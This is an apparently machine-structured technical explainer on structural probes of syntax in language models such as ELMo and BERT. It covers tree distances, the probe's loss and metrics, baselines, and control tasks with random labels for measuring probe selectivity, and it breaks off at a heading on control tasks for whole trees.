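# Control tasks and selectivity tests for structural probes of syntax

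## Training a structural probe and reading its scores

Structural probes test whether a language model's internal vectors encode the grammatical structure of sentences. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method and applied it to ELMo and BERT, two models trained on raw English text without grammatical trees. The probe is a single matrix trained on sentences with known trees. After the matrix transformed a model's word vectors, the distances between them matched distances in the tree closely enough for a simple algorithm to rebuild most of the tree. Researchers still argue about what such scores mean because the matrix was trained on trees. The model's vectors may already encode the tree, or the matrix may have learned to produce it.

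### Trees, distances and word vectors

Dependency grammar describes a sentence through links between pairs of words, each linking a head to its dependent. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the head as the central organizing word and the dependent as a kind of modifier. In "the dog chased cats", "chased" is the head of its subject "dog" and its object "cats", and "dog" is the head of "the". Such links form a tree when one word (the root, here "chased") has no head, every other word has exactly one, and a single path leads from the root to each word. Ignoring the direction of the links gives an undirected tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links, or edges, on the path between them. It is 1 for "dog" and "chased" and 3 for "the" and "cats".

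Adjacent words in a sentence can belong to different parts of its syntax tree. Stanford NLP's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but the chef is out of food, so "was" connects to "chef", with five words between them. A model will better predict what follows if its vectors reflect this connection, which is the reason to expect some syntax in the vectors of a model that was never taught syntax.

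The full list of pairwise distances determines the undirected tree, since joining every pair at distance 1 rebuilds it. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, prove that trees and distances determine each other, and add that the ranking of the distances alone is enough to recover the tree. A probe can therefore look for a tree in a set of vectors by looking for the tree's distances.

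By Cayley's formula, *n* words have $n^{n-2}$ possible undirected trees: 16 for four words, 16,807 for seven, and about 2.6 × 10²³ for twenty. A random guess at a whole twenty-word tree will almost certainly be wrong, but some of its edges may still be right. A tree uses *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a tree drawn at random shares on average 2/*n* of its edges with the correct one. For a score that counts correct edges, chance level is therefore half for a four-word sentence and a tenth for a twenty-word sentence.

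The correct trees come from a treebank, a corpus that pairs each sentence with an analysis of its structure. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, whose Wall Street Journal text is annotated with nested phrases, which a set of rules converts into word-to-word links. Jurafsky and Martin point out that such conversions never produce crossing links, so they are wrong on every sentence that needs one. The treebank's tree is called the gold tree, and a probe's score measures agreement with it, even where the gold tree is wrong.

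A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large and ELMo. ELMo and BERT compute a vector for each word token (each occurrence of a word in a text) from the surrounding sentence, so "store" has different vectors in different sentences. Older methods such as word2vec gave each word type (each entry in the vocabulary) one fixed vector. ELMo and BERT compute their vectors in layers, each working on the output of the layer below. The model's representation of a sentence at a given layer consists of the vectors that layer assigns to the sentence's words.

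A probe is a small supervised model trained to predict a linguistic property from these vectors while the language model stays frozen. It can only show whether the language model encodes syntax in a form that the probe can extract, and, as Stanford NLP concedes, this doesn't settle whether the model has learned syntax.

### The matrix and its loss

The structural probe is one matrix, *B*, with *k* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of the word vectors. For two words with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, the probe predicts

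$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = (B(h_i-h_j))^\top (B(h_i-h_j))$$

The probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the difference by *B*, and sums the squares of the entries in the result. A language model's vectors encode much besides syntax, so distances between the raw vectors would be a poor guide to the tree. *B* selects and rescales the directions that help predict distances in the tree. The probe's rank is the number of independent dimensions *B* keeps, which is at most *k*. Hewitt and Manning used a square *B* for their main results, but in a separate experiment they found that accuracy stopped rising beyond 64 or 128 rows.

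Training looks for the *B* that minimises

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}, \qquad \text{with } g_{ij} = \left| d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 - d_T(w_i,w_j) \right|$$

where $d_T$ is the tree distance. For each training sentence *s*, the inner sum runs over all pairs of words and adds up the absolute gaps between the tree distance and the predicted squared distance (an L1 loss, in the jargon). A sentence of |*s*| words has |*s*|² pairs, and the division keeps long sentences from dominating. Hewitt and Manning fitted *B* by gradient descent, in batches of 20 sentences and for at most 40 passes over the data, and cut the learning rate tenfold whenever the loss on a separate development set stopped improving. The recipe has barely changed since. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still combines squared distances and an L1 loss with a matrix of 64 rows.

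The square looks odd because tree distances obey the triangle inequality and squared distances need not. Hewitt and Manning kept it because it worked better in practice, and noted that it does not harm the recovered tree, since squaring preserves the order of the distances. Hall Maudslay and colleagues credit Coenen and colleagues (2019) with a later theoretical motivation, which starts from the problem of placing a tree in ordinary Euclidean space. If every edge of a tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras two words *m* edges apart have a squared distance of exactly *m*. Unsquared distances cannot match the tree in this way, because a head with three dependents would have to lie at the midpoint between each pair of them, which is impossible unless two of the dependents coincide.

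### From distances to a score

Suppose that a trained probe returns the following values for "the dog chased cats".

| Word pair | Tree distance | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| the–dog | 1 | 1.2 |
| dog–chased | 1 | 0.9 |
| chased–cats | 1 | 1.4 |
| the–chased | 2 | 1.3 |
| dog–cats | 2 | 2.1 |
| the–cats | 3 | 2.8 |

None of the predictions is exactly right. The absolute errors add up to 1.7, counting each pair once. The largest is 0.7, for "the" and "chased", which the probe places much too close together.

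The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree of these distances, which is the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to add edges from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. Dog–chased (0.9) comes first, then the–dog (1.2). The–chased (1.3) is next, but it is skipped because "the" and "chased" are already connected through "dog". Chased–cats (1.4) completes the tree. The tree contains all three gold edges, even though the probe assigned a shorter distance to the false edge the–chased than to the true edge chased–cats.

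The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of gold edges that the recovered tree contains, here 3 out of 3. If the prediction for the–chased drops from 1.3 to 1.1, that edge enters the tree before the–dog, which is then left out because it would close a loop. UUAS falls to 2/3, although the total gap grows only from 1.7 to 1.9. A small change in the quantity that training minimises can therefore lower UUAS by a third or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the order in which edges enter the tree changes.

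The other standard metric, distance Spearman or DSpr., doesn't use the spanning tree. For each word, it ranks the other words by predicted distance and correlates that ranking with the gold one. Hewitt and Manning average these correlations over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. Our sentence is too short to be included, but it still shows how the metric behaves. With the original predictions, and leaving out each word's zero distance to itself, the average correlation is about 0.72. "The" and "cats" score 1, and "dog" scores 0.87. "Chased" scores 0 because the probe puts "cats" furthest from it, when "the" should be furthest. DSpr. can therefore be mediocre even when the predicted tree is flawless. After the change to 1.1, the average drops to about 0.59.

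### Hewitt and Manning's results

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the standard splits of the Penn Treebank and excluded punctuation when computing UUAS. The table gives their scores for distance, with UUAS as a percentage.

| Source of the distances | UUAS | DSpr. |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Distance-weighted averages of layer 0 | 51.7 | 0.61 |
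| Untrained BiLSTM over layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

At its best, the probe places about five edges in six correctly. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. Their 64-row probe, trained on BERT-base vectors from half a layer above layer 7, scored 81.5 on the treebank's development sentences. Four other models, with up to six billion parameters, scored between 76 and 79. Scores also depend a good deal on the layer probed. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained on 40,000 one-clause sentences and found that BERT's UUAS levels off around the middle layers. Earlier work had found a decline in the higher layers, which *Derivational Probing* probably did not see because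 it blended each layer's vectors with those of all the layers below.

The top four rows are baselines. Hewitt and Manning wanted them to contain information useful for training a parser, but not to be able to parse by themselves.

The left-to-right chain joins each word to the next without using a probe. It scores 48.9 because nearly half of the edges in this text link neighbouring words. A model whose vectors recorded only word positions should reach the same score, so a score around 50 is not evidence of syntax.

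ELMo's layer 0 computes each word's vector from its spelling alone, without using neighbouring words or position. The probe scores 26.8 on these vectors, far below the chain, so word identity alone is unlikely to explain the later scores. However, the baseline has a handicap that has little to do with syntax. Two occurrences of the same word type have identical vectors, so their predicted distance is zero for any *B*, and the spanning tree always joins them. In a sentence with two instances of "the", this produces a wrong edge however the probe is trained.

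Hewitt and Manning also replaced each word's vector with a weighted average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, halving the weight with each additional word of distance. Neighbouring words get similar averages because they draw mostly on the same vectors, and this restores approximate information about word order. The averages score only 2.8 points higher than the chain, so mixing in nearby words does not by itself produce trees.

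The untrained BiLSTM is the most informative of the four baselines. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, and a BiLSTM does so in both directions. Hewitt and Manning put a BiLSTM with random weights on top of the layer-0 vectors and gave it the same dimensions as ELMo's. The difference between this baseline and ELMo layer 1 is therefore training on text, which adds 17.2 points. The table has no untrained counterpart for BERT, which is a transformer, a different kind of network. An untrained transformer might score higher or lower than the BiLSTM's 59.8.

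### Can the probe learn to parse?

Hewitt and Manning take the baselines to confirm that their probe can't "learn to parse" on top of just any informative representation, as more complex probes might. This matters because, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues note, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data could learn any task, and we could then learn nothing about the vectors from its success.

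The probe's design supports the claim. The probe computes the distance between two words from their two vectors alone, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. Building the spanning tree does take the whole sentence into account, but that step has no parameters to train.

The baselines are weaker support than the wording suggests. The probe on an untrained BiLSTM, which has learned nothing about English, beats the chain by 10.9 points. Hewitt and Manning looked at the trees and found mostly simple departures from a chain, which may well be right. But the information about which departures to make must come from the treebank, through *B*, from what ELMo's layer 0 already encoded about individual words, or both. In either case, the probe has built part of a tree from representations that contained none.

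The baselines also leave out vectors that cleanly encode each word's grammatical class and position but no tree, which "any informative representation" ought to include. The chain has only position, layer 0 has only word identity, and the other two mix words and order in a way that a linear map may struggle to undo. A trained *B* might parse rather well from cleaner cues, and BERT's vectors could easily contain them.

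In a more direct challenge, Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix and its number of parameters and changed only the loss. They used a structured perceptron loss, a conventional way to train a parser. It compares the total edge length of the minimum spanning tree with that of the gold tree, both measured with the current distances, and is zero when the two trees agree. On the top layer of multilingual BERT, this parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where the difference was 11.1 points. The data and model differ from Hewitt and Manning's, so the 11.1 points cannot be added to their score of 82.5. The structural probe had a higher DSpr. in all nine languages.

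The split makes sense because the perceptron only has to sort pairs of words into near and far, and the spanning tree algorithm builds a tree from that, whereas the L1 loss requires the whole ranking of distances. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from the recovered trees, the average difference in DSpr. between the two methods fell to 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS, mainly because parsing researchers understand it better.

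One reviewer objected that a loss built on trees makes it impossible to ask whether the probe discovered the trees organically. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. The reply seems right, so the objection applies to both methods. A linear map of this size can become a better parser than the structural probe if it is trained with a parsing loss. The contrast between a probe that reads off trees and a parser that computes them is therefore less sharp than the phrase "learn to parse" implies. The baselines show only that, with the L1 loss, the probe parses badly from isolated words and from averages over neighbouring words, and moderately well from an untrained network.

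A newer control is more favourable to Hewitt and Manning. Vigneaux and colleagues trained the same 64-row probe on the same treebank, using vectors from a variant of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) trained only on sentences with scrambled word order. UUAS ranged from 8.4 to 9.3 per cent across layers. A random tree would score about the same on a twenty-word sentence, so the treebank and the matrix had contributed almost nothing. These scores are strangely low, however, since context-free ELMo vectors gave 26.8 per cent and the scrambled model's vectors should carry word identity too. Until someone explains the gap, this result is better evidence that the probe can fail completely than a measure of how well it can score from word identity alone.

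### Three readings of a high score

At least three factors, alone or in combination, could explain why a probe on BERT recovers 82.5 per cent of the edges in held-out sentences.

The representation may encode the tree. If so, BERT has computed the sentence's structure by layer 15 and stored it as distances, and *B* only discards the directions that hold other information. Hewitt and Manning favour this view and make the strong claim that the geometry of the space encodes the tree distance between every pair of words, even those far apart in the tree. The best evidence for this view in their paper is the 17.2-point gap between ELMo and its untrained counterpart. The gap shows that training on text put something useful into the vectors, but not that it was a tree.

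Alternatively, the probe may have memorised its training data. A square *B* for BERT-large has 1,048,576 entries, and Vigneaux and colleagues count 800,466 scored edges in the usual training portion of the Penn Treebank, so the matrix has plenty of room. Memorised training trees would not directly help with new sentences, but memorised facts about words would, since most words in a new sentence also appear in the training data. A matrix that has stored where particular verbs and nouns tend to attach can use this on the test set and appear to be reading syntax. The low score of ELMo's layer 0 is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the probe needs only word identity. It is little evidence against other versions, because layer 0 is handicapped by repeated words and has no position information to combine with the stored facts.

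The last possibility is that the probe infers the tree from simpler cues. Suppose that BERT's vectors record each word's position and whether it is a determiner, a noun or a verb. *B* could then learn from the treebank to place neighbouring words close together and determiners close to nouns. Because these rules are general, the probe would do well on new sentences and even on new words, so a held-out test set could not show that it was relying on them. This strategy works fairly well in English, where position alone gives a score of 48.9 points. Word identity is also informative in a related task. When Hewitt and Manning trained probes to predict a word's depth in the tree, the probe on the context-free vectors of layer 0 picked the correct root in 54.3 per cent of sentences.

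Vigneaux and colleagues found a pattern that fits this last account. They broke down the UUAS of BERT-base by 42 grammatical relations to see which ones the probe recovers well. Recovery drops steeply as the number of words between head and dependent grows, at least over the first few words. It is also worse for relations whose heads are more varied, by a measure that counts similar words as less varied. Together with the spread of the distances, these two factors account for 74 per cent of the variation between relations. Cues such as position and word identity work best for close, predictable pairs, and Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on the particular words involved than on abstract syntactic properties. Still, a model that encoded trees imperfectly would probably also lose its long and unusual edges first, and the breakdown by relation cannot distinguish such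 a model from a probe that constructs the tree itself from other cues.

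## Running a control task with random labels

A held-out test set cannot show whether a probe has memorised facts about words, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They train the probe a second time on the same sentences and vectors, but with labels it can only get right by remembering individual words. If the probe does nearly as well on this control task as on the linguistic task, memorisation could account for much of its linguistic score.

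They applied the idea to two tasks. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word a grammatical class, and dependency edge prediction picks each word's head.

### One random label per word type

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one random "control behaviour", independently of all the others.
2. Relabel the corpus, giving every token the output that its type's behaviour prescribes, whatever the sentence.
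3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the relabelled training sentences, and score it on relabelled held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the linguistic task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

For tagging, a behaviour is one of the 45 tags in the Penn Treebank. Hewitt and Liang draw tags in proportion to how often they occur in the corpus, so the control labels have about the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose "dog" gets the tag for past-tense verbs and "the" gets the tag for numbers. Every "dog" in the training and test sentences is then labelled as a past-tense verb, and every "the" as a number. No language model can have learned these labels in advance. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and map it to the assigned label.

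It matters that the random labels belong to word types. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, describes its control task as following Hewitt and Liang, but assigns a random answer letter to each question in a benchmark. Because these labels are independent, memorising the training questions doesn't help with the held-out ones, and even a huge probe should score about 25 per cent on them. Selectivity is then accuracy minus chance, and the control doesn't measure memorisation.

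### Edges that do not form trees

In edge prediction, the correct output is the position of a word's head. Sentences differ in length, so a behaviour such as "attach to word 12" would often be impossible to follow. Hewitt and Liang use three behaviours that work in any sentence: a word attaches to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. They randomly assign one of the three to each word type, with equal probability.

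The attachments need not form a tree, because each word type draws its behaviour independently. In "the dog chased cats", for example, "the" might draw the last word, "dog" might draw itself, and "chased" and "cats" might both draw the first word. Then "the" and "cats" attach to each other, forming a loop, "chased" attaches to "the", and "dog" is connected to no other word.

Edge prediction can use these labels because the probe predicts each word's head separately, and Hewitt and Liang score each prediction separately (they leave out the root). A structural probe could not train on them because "dog" has no path to the other words, so its tree distances are undefined.

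The three behaviours also make the control easier than it looks, because a probe that ignored the vectors and attached every word to itself would be correct about a third of the time.

### Unseen words and the ceiling

A probe cannot learn the random label of a word type that is missing from its training data. Control accuracy therefore has a ceiling: the share of held-out tokens whose types occur in the training data, plus the share guessed correctly among the rest. If 4 per cent of the held-out tokens are new words and one guess in ten is right, the ceiling is 96.4 per cent. The highest control accuracy that can be calculated from Hewitt and Liang's tables is 95.5 per cent, so their ceiling cannot have been much lower.

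The ceiling on control accuracy depends on the data. When the treebank is small, or each word in the language has many forms, more of the held-out tokens are words that did not appear in the training data. This lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity, even though the probe is no worse at memorising.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme case in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. In part of their work on the Pythia language models, they trained probes to predict how probable short token sequences are, with no sequence appearing in both the training and test sets. They point out that memorising control targets then doesn't help at test time. The control score is therefore almost zero, and subtracting it leaves selectivity close to the ordinary score.

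*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, deliberately uses a split of this kind to guard against memorisation. A probe cannot have memorised a word it never saw in training. This is more direct than a control task, but it would be hard to apply to trees, because almost every English sentence contains "the", "of" or "is", which nobody can keep out of the training data.

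### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on ELMo's first contextual layer, with 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank. For tags, the linear probe maps a word's vector directly to 45 scores. MLP-1 (a multilayer perceptron) adds one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and MLP-2 adds two. For edges, the bilinear probe gives word *j* the score $h_j^\top A h_i$ as a possible head of word *i* and picks the word with the highest score. The MLPs compute each score from the two words' concatenated vectors.

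The bilinear probe is the structural probe's nearest relative among these. With $M = B^\top B$, the structural probe's squared distance expands to

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = h_i^\top M h_i + h_j^\top M h_j - 2\,h_i^\top M h_j$$

and the last term has the bilinear form. The bilinear probe is freer, because *A* need not be symmetric and can therefore treat heads and dependents differently.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
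|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In tagging, the hidden layer in MLP-1 adds only 0.1 points of linguistic accuracy over the linear probe, but 21.6 points of control accuracy. MLP-1 can therefore memorize an arbitrary label for nearly every word in its training data, even though it performs almost the same as the linear probe on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain in tagging may come from the probe's own capacity. Even the linear probe predicts 71.2 per cent of the random labels correctly. It could do this without memorizing most of the vocabulary, because a small number of very common words make up much of any text.

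On edge prediction, even the bilinear probe reaches 82.4 per cent on the control task. MLP-1 has negative selectivity, which means that it learned the arbitrary attachments slightly better than the real heads. ELMo's vectors may still encode a great deal of syntax, because the control is an easier task. The probe only has to recall which of three behaviours each word was assigned, whereas a word's real head depends on the rest of the sentence. For the same reason, a selectivity of 6.6 on edges is not comparable with 26.0 on tags. But a probe that can memorise this well could have used stored facts about words to reach 92.3 per cent, so that score is weak evidence about the representation.

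### Making a probe more selective

Researchers usually correct an overly powerful probe with regularisation, which restricts it during training so that it does better on new data. The gap between training and test accuracy, which they use to judge whether regularisation has worked, is a poor guide here because facts the probe memorises about words also help it on the test set.

Dropout, the most popular method, sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. With a share of 0.4, the selectivity of MLP-1 on tags slipped from 4.5 to 4.1 and that of MLP-2 from 4.2 to 3.4. On edges, the two MLPs moved by about a point or less, in opposite directions. The bilinear probe behaved quite differently. Its accuracy rose from 89.0 to 90.4 while its control accuracy fell from 82.4 to 73.7, for a selectivity of 16.7. (The paper's text attributes the 16.7 to the bilinear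 probe without regularisation, but its table places it in the dropout row.)

Weight decay penalises large weights. A setting of 0.1 raised MLP-1's selectivity on edges from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. For the bilinear probe, Hewitt and Liang chose a weight decay of 0.01, which gave an accuracy of 91.0 and a selectivity of 7.9. Dropout made this probe more than twice as selective, although they write that their chosen settings beat dropout in all cases. Because the bilinear probe is the closest to a structural probe, their general verdict against dropout needs testing before it is applied to structural probes.

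They also cut the training set to 4,000 and then 400 sentences, reasoning that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary. This raised selectivity on tags with little loss of linguistic accuracy, but linguistic accuracy on edges dropped significantly. Part of the gain on tags must be mechanical, because 400 sentences contain far fewer word types, which lowers the maximum possible control accuracy.

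Stopping training early made little difference on tags but improved the selectivity of the MLPs on edges. Limiting a matrix's rank or a hidden layer's size worked better for tags.

### Comparing layers

Several studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with selectivity and added an untrained BiLSTM, as Hewitt and Manning had done for the structural probe. The control accuracies below are tagging accuracy minus selectivity.

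| Vectors | Tags, linear: accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Edges, bilinear: accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

(The bilinear scores for layer 1 differ slightly from those in the earlier table, as they do in the paper.)

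From layer 1 to layer 2, tagging accuracy falls by 0.6 points and selectivity rises by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word a vector belongs to at layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this to tag. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy would have little to do with parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post about the paper, says the result only reopens the question and doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

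In the post, Stanford NLP is less careful about the untrained network. With MLP-1, tagging accuracy is 97.0 per cent on ELMo's layer 2 and 97.1 per cent on the untrained BiLSTM, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training contributed nothing. Because probes on layer 2 are more selective, Stanford NLP infers that they must rely on properties that emerged in training. "Must" is too strong, because MLP-1 still gets 88.2 per cent of the random labels right on layer 2 and so has ample access to word identity there.

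In the edge results, the bilinear probe is 5.2 points less accurate on layer 2 and slightly less selective, although the paper's summary says that layer 2 is more selective for every probe.

The selectivity of −4.3 for the untrained BiLSTM means that the probe learned random attachments better than real ones. It still found the right head for 79.9 per cent of words, whereas the structural probe recovered only 59.8 per cent of edges from a similar network. The two tasks and scoring rules differ, but a bilinear map can evidently learn a good deal of parsing from a treebank, given distinguishable words in some order. A score of 80 per cent from such a probe on a trained model would therefore show almost nothing about that model.

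### Is memorising random labels the right test?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but doubt that a random-label task is a good basis for judging them, because it is so unlike natural language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. Because the task contains no ambiguity, the best solution is a lookup table with no trained parameters. It returns the label that a word had in training and, for unseen words, the most frequent label.

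Hewitt and Liang could reply that they want to detect lookup tables. They say they designed control tasks to have strong non-linguistic structure, and a probe that can imitate a lookup table can also store real facts about words.

But the objection does expose a gap, because a control task tests only a probe's memory of particular words. It cannot show whether the probe builds its answers by combining cues such as position and word class, which is the more worrying possibility for structural probes. Stanford NLP illustrates the danger with a toy language in which a model's vectors don't distinguish two parts of speech. The probe separates them anyway, by combining what the vectors do encode with its memory of particular words.

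Control accuracy also doesn't show how well a probe could do on the real task by memorising words. Measuring that requires a classifier that is given only the words. Wang and colleagues used one as a baseline when they trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The baseline, which was given only the last word before the verb, was right 84.7 per cent of the time, and the probe reached about 93 per cent. The difference of about eight points estimates what the vectors add to that word more directly than any score on random labels does.

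Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, since learning a language involves memorising its words. Li and Subramani (2025) encountered this problem in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which probed 25 language models with up to eight billion parameters. One probe predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6, where perfect accuracy is 1. Another predicted the word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. In English models, the lexeme probe's accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, but its selectivity was close to zero in all layers.

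Li and Subramani take this to mean that surface correlations mostly drive the early lexeme accuracy. However, each lexeme has only a few forms, so learning lexemes is almost the same task as learning an arbitrary label for every form. Selectivity would therefore be low even if the vectors encoded lexemes perfectly. This is less of a problem for syntax, because a word's head changes from sentence to sentence.

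The two sides also disagree about which probe represents the model more faithfully. When Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of linear and MLP-1 taggers, the MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular. They suspect that the MLP detects "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combines them into a distinction that ELMo may not make. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so a researcher who uses it will misread the vectors less often. Their answer assumes that accuracy on the treebank measures faithfulness to the model, which is the point in dispute, and a few tagging errors are too little evidence to resolve it.

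### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). They compared a linear probe and an MLP with a prompting method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the label. They then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with all its parameters reset to random values. The table shows accuracy on a tagging control task.

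| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 48.8 | 35.8 |

If control accuracy measured only the probe, it would be the same in both columns, but it differs by 13 points even for the linear probe. Selectivity on the trained model ranks prompting last of the three methods, at 19.8 against 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet prompting learned the least real tagging from the random model, where its accuracy was 13.1, barely above the 12.6 from always guessing the most common tag. The two kinds of control therefore give different answers about which method learns least on its own.

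Li and colleagues are right about the wording. To recall a word's label, the probe must first recognise the word, which is easier with some vectors than with others. Hewitt and Liang make the same point when they describe the task, and their comparison of layers depends on it.

The finding does more damage to a defence by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They measure a probe's error by its cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe gives the correct labels lower probability, and split it into three parts:

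$$H(p,q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here *T* stands for the labels and *R* for the vectors. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the labels, and the mutual information $I(T;R)$ is how much the vectors reduce it. The last term measures how far the probe's predictions *q* fall short of the best possible predictions *p*. A low loss can thus come from informative vectors or from a probe that has learned the task well, which matches the distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the vectors, subtract the loss on the linguistic task from the loss on the control task, and obtain $I(T;R)$ minus an error term.

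Once somebody has drawn the labels, that assumption fails. A control label is a function of the word type, so vectors that identify the word also determine its label. If they do so perfectly, the same algebra gives

$$\text{control loss} - \text{linguistic loss} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{linguistic}} - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the real labels that remains once the vectors are known. For a perfect probe both KL terms are zero, and the difference can never be positive, however much syntax the vectors hold. Selectivity is informative only for probes too limited to recognise and remember every word.

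Zhu and Rudzicz also report that selectivity agrees closely with a rival criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, which alters the vectors instead of the labels. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call these correlations high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate no better. It seems more natural to call all of these correlations weak.

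### Selectivity as a joint measure

Selectivity can still describe a probe and a representation together. Stanford NLP defines it as the difference that a probe family achieves "for a given representation". In Hewitt and Liang's tagging results, both the probe and the representation affect control accuracy. Replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 on ELMo's layer 1 raises it from 71.2 to 92.8, while moving the linear probe from the untrained BiLSTM to ELMo's layer 2 lowers it from 75.7 to 65.2.

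Selectivity is safer for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations. Probes on one representation receive the same words and vectors, and the one with the lower control accuracy has less opportunity to rely on memory. A difference in selectivity between representations is ambiguous, because a layer can be more selective when its words are harder to recognise, even if it encodes grammar no better. ELMo's layer 2 is more selective for tags than layer 1 only because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower, while its linguistic accuracy is 0.6 points lower. It is therefore better to report both accuracies than their difference alone.

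Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, expresses selectivity as a function of the probe, the model and the datasets. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, show why the datasets matter. They built a tagging control task for six African languages, with random tags drawn in proportion to their real frequencies, and used it to test seven language models. Their probe was an MLP with a hidden layer of 50 units.

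Selectivity at the best layer ranged from 31 to 43 points for isiXhosa and from −0.8 to 7.6 for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low Igbo scores to the scarcity of Igbo and related languages in the models' training data, which doesn't fit their results well. AfriBERTa, which was trained on Igbo, has the lowest Igbo score (−0.8), while XLM-R-base, which was not, reaches 6.0. AfriBERTa was not trained on isiXhosa, yet its isiXhosa score of 30.9 is higher than any model's score in any of the other five languages. The high isiXhosa scores are more likely due to the ceiling on control-task accuracy. isiXhosa expresses much of its grammar through long, varied word forms, so a test set probably contains many forms that the probe never saw in training.

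Comparisons between models are more convincing within a language, because the words and the ceiling stay the same. AfroXLMR-large, a version of XLM-R-large with further training on African languages, is more selective than the original in all six languages, by 2 to 7 points. The gap could still arise because word identity is harder to read from AfroXLMR-large, so the separate accuracies on the real and control tasks matter here too.

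Aduah and Meyer did not extend the control task to named entities because a name can span several words, and they saw no obvious way to turn one random behaviour per word type into labels for whole spans. For that task, they instead probed randomly reinitialised copies of the models.

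## Building a control task for whole trees

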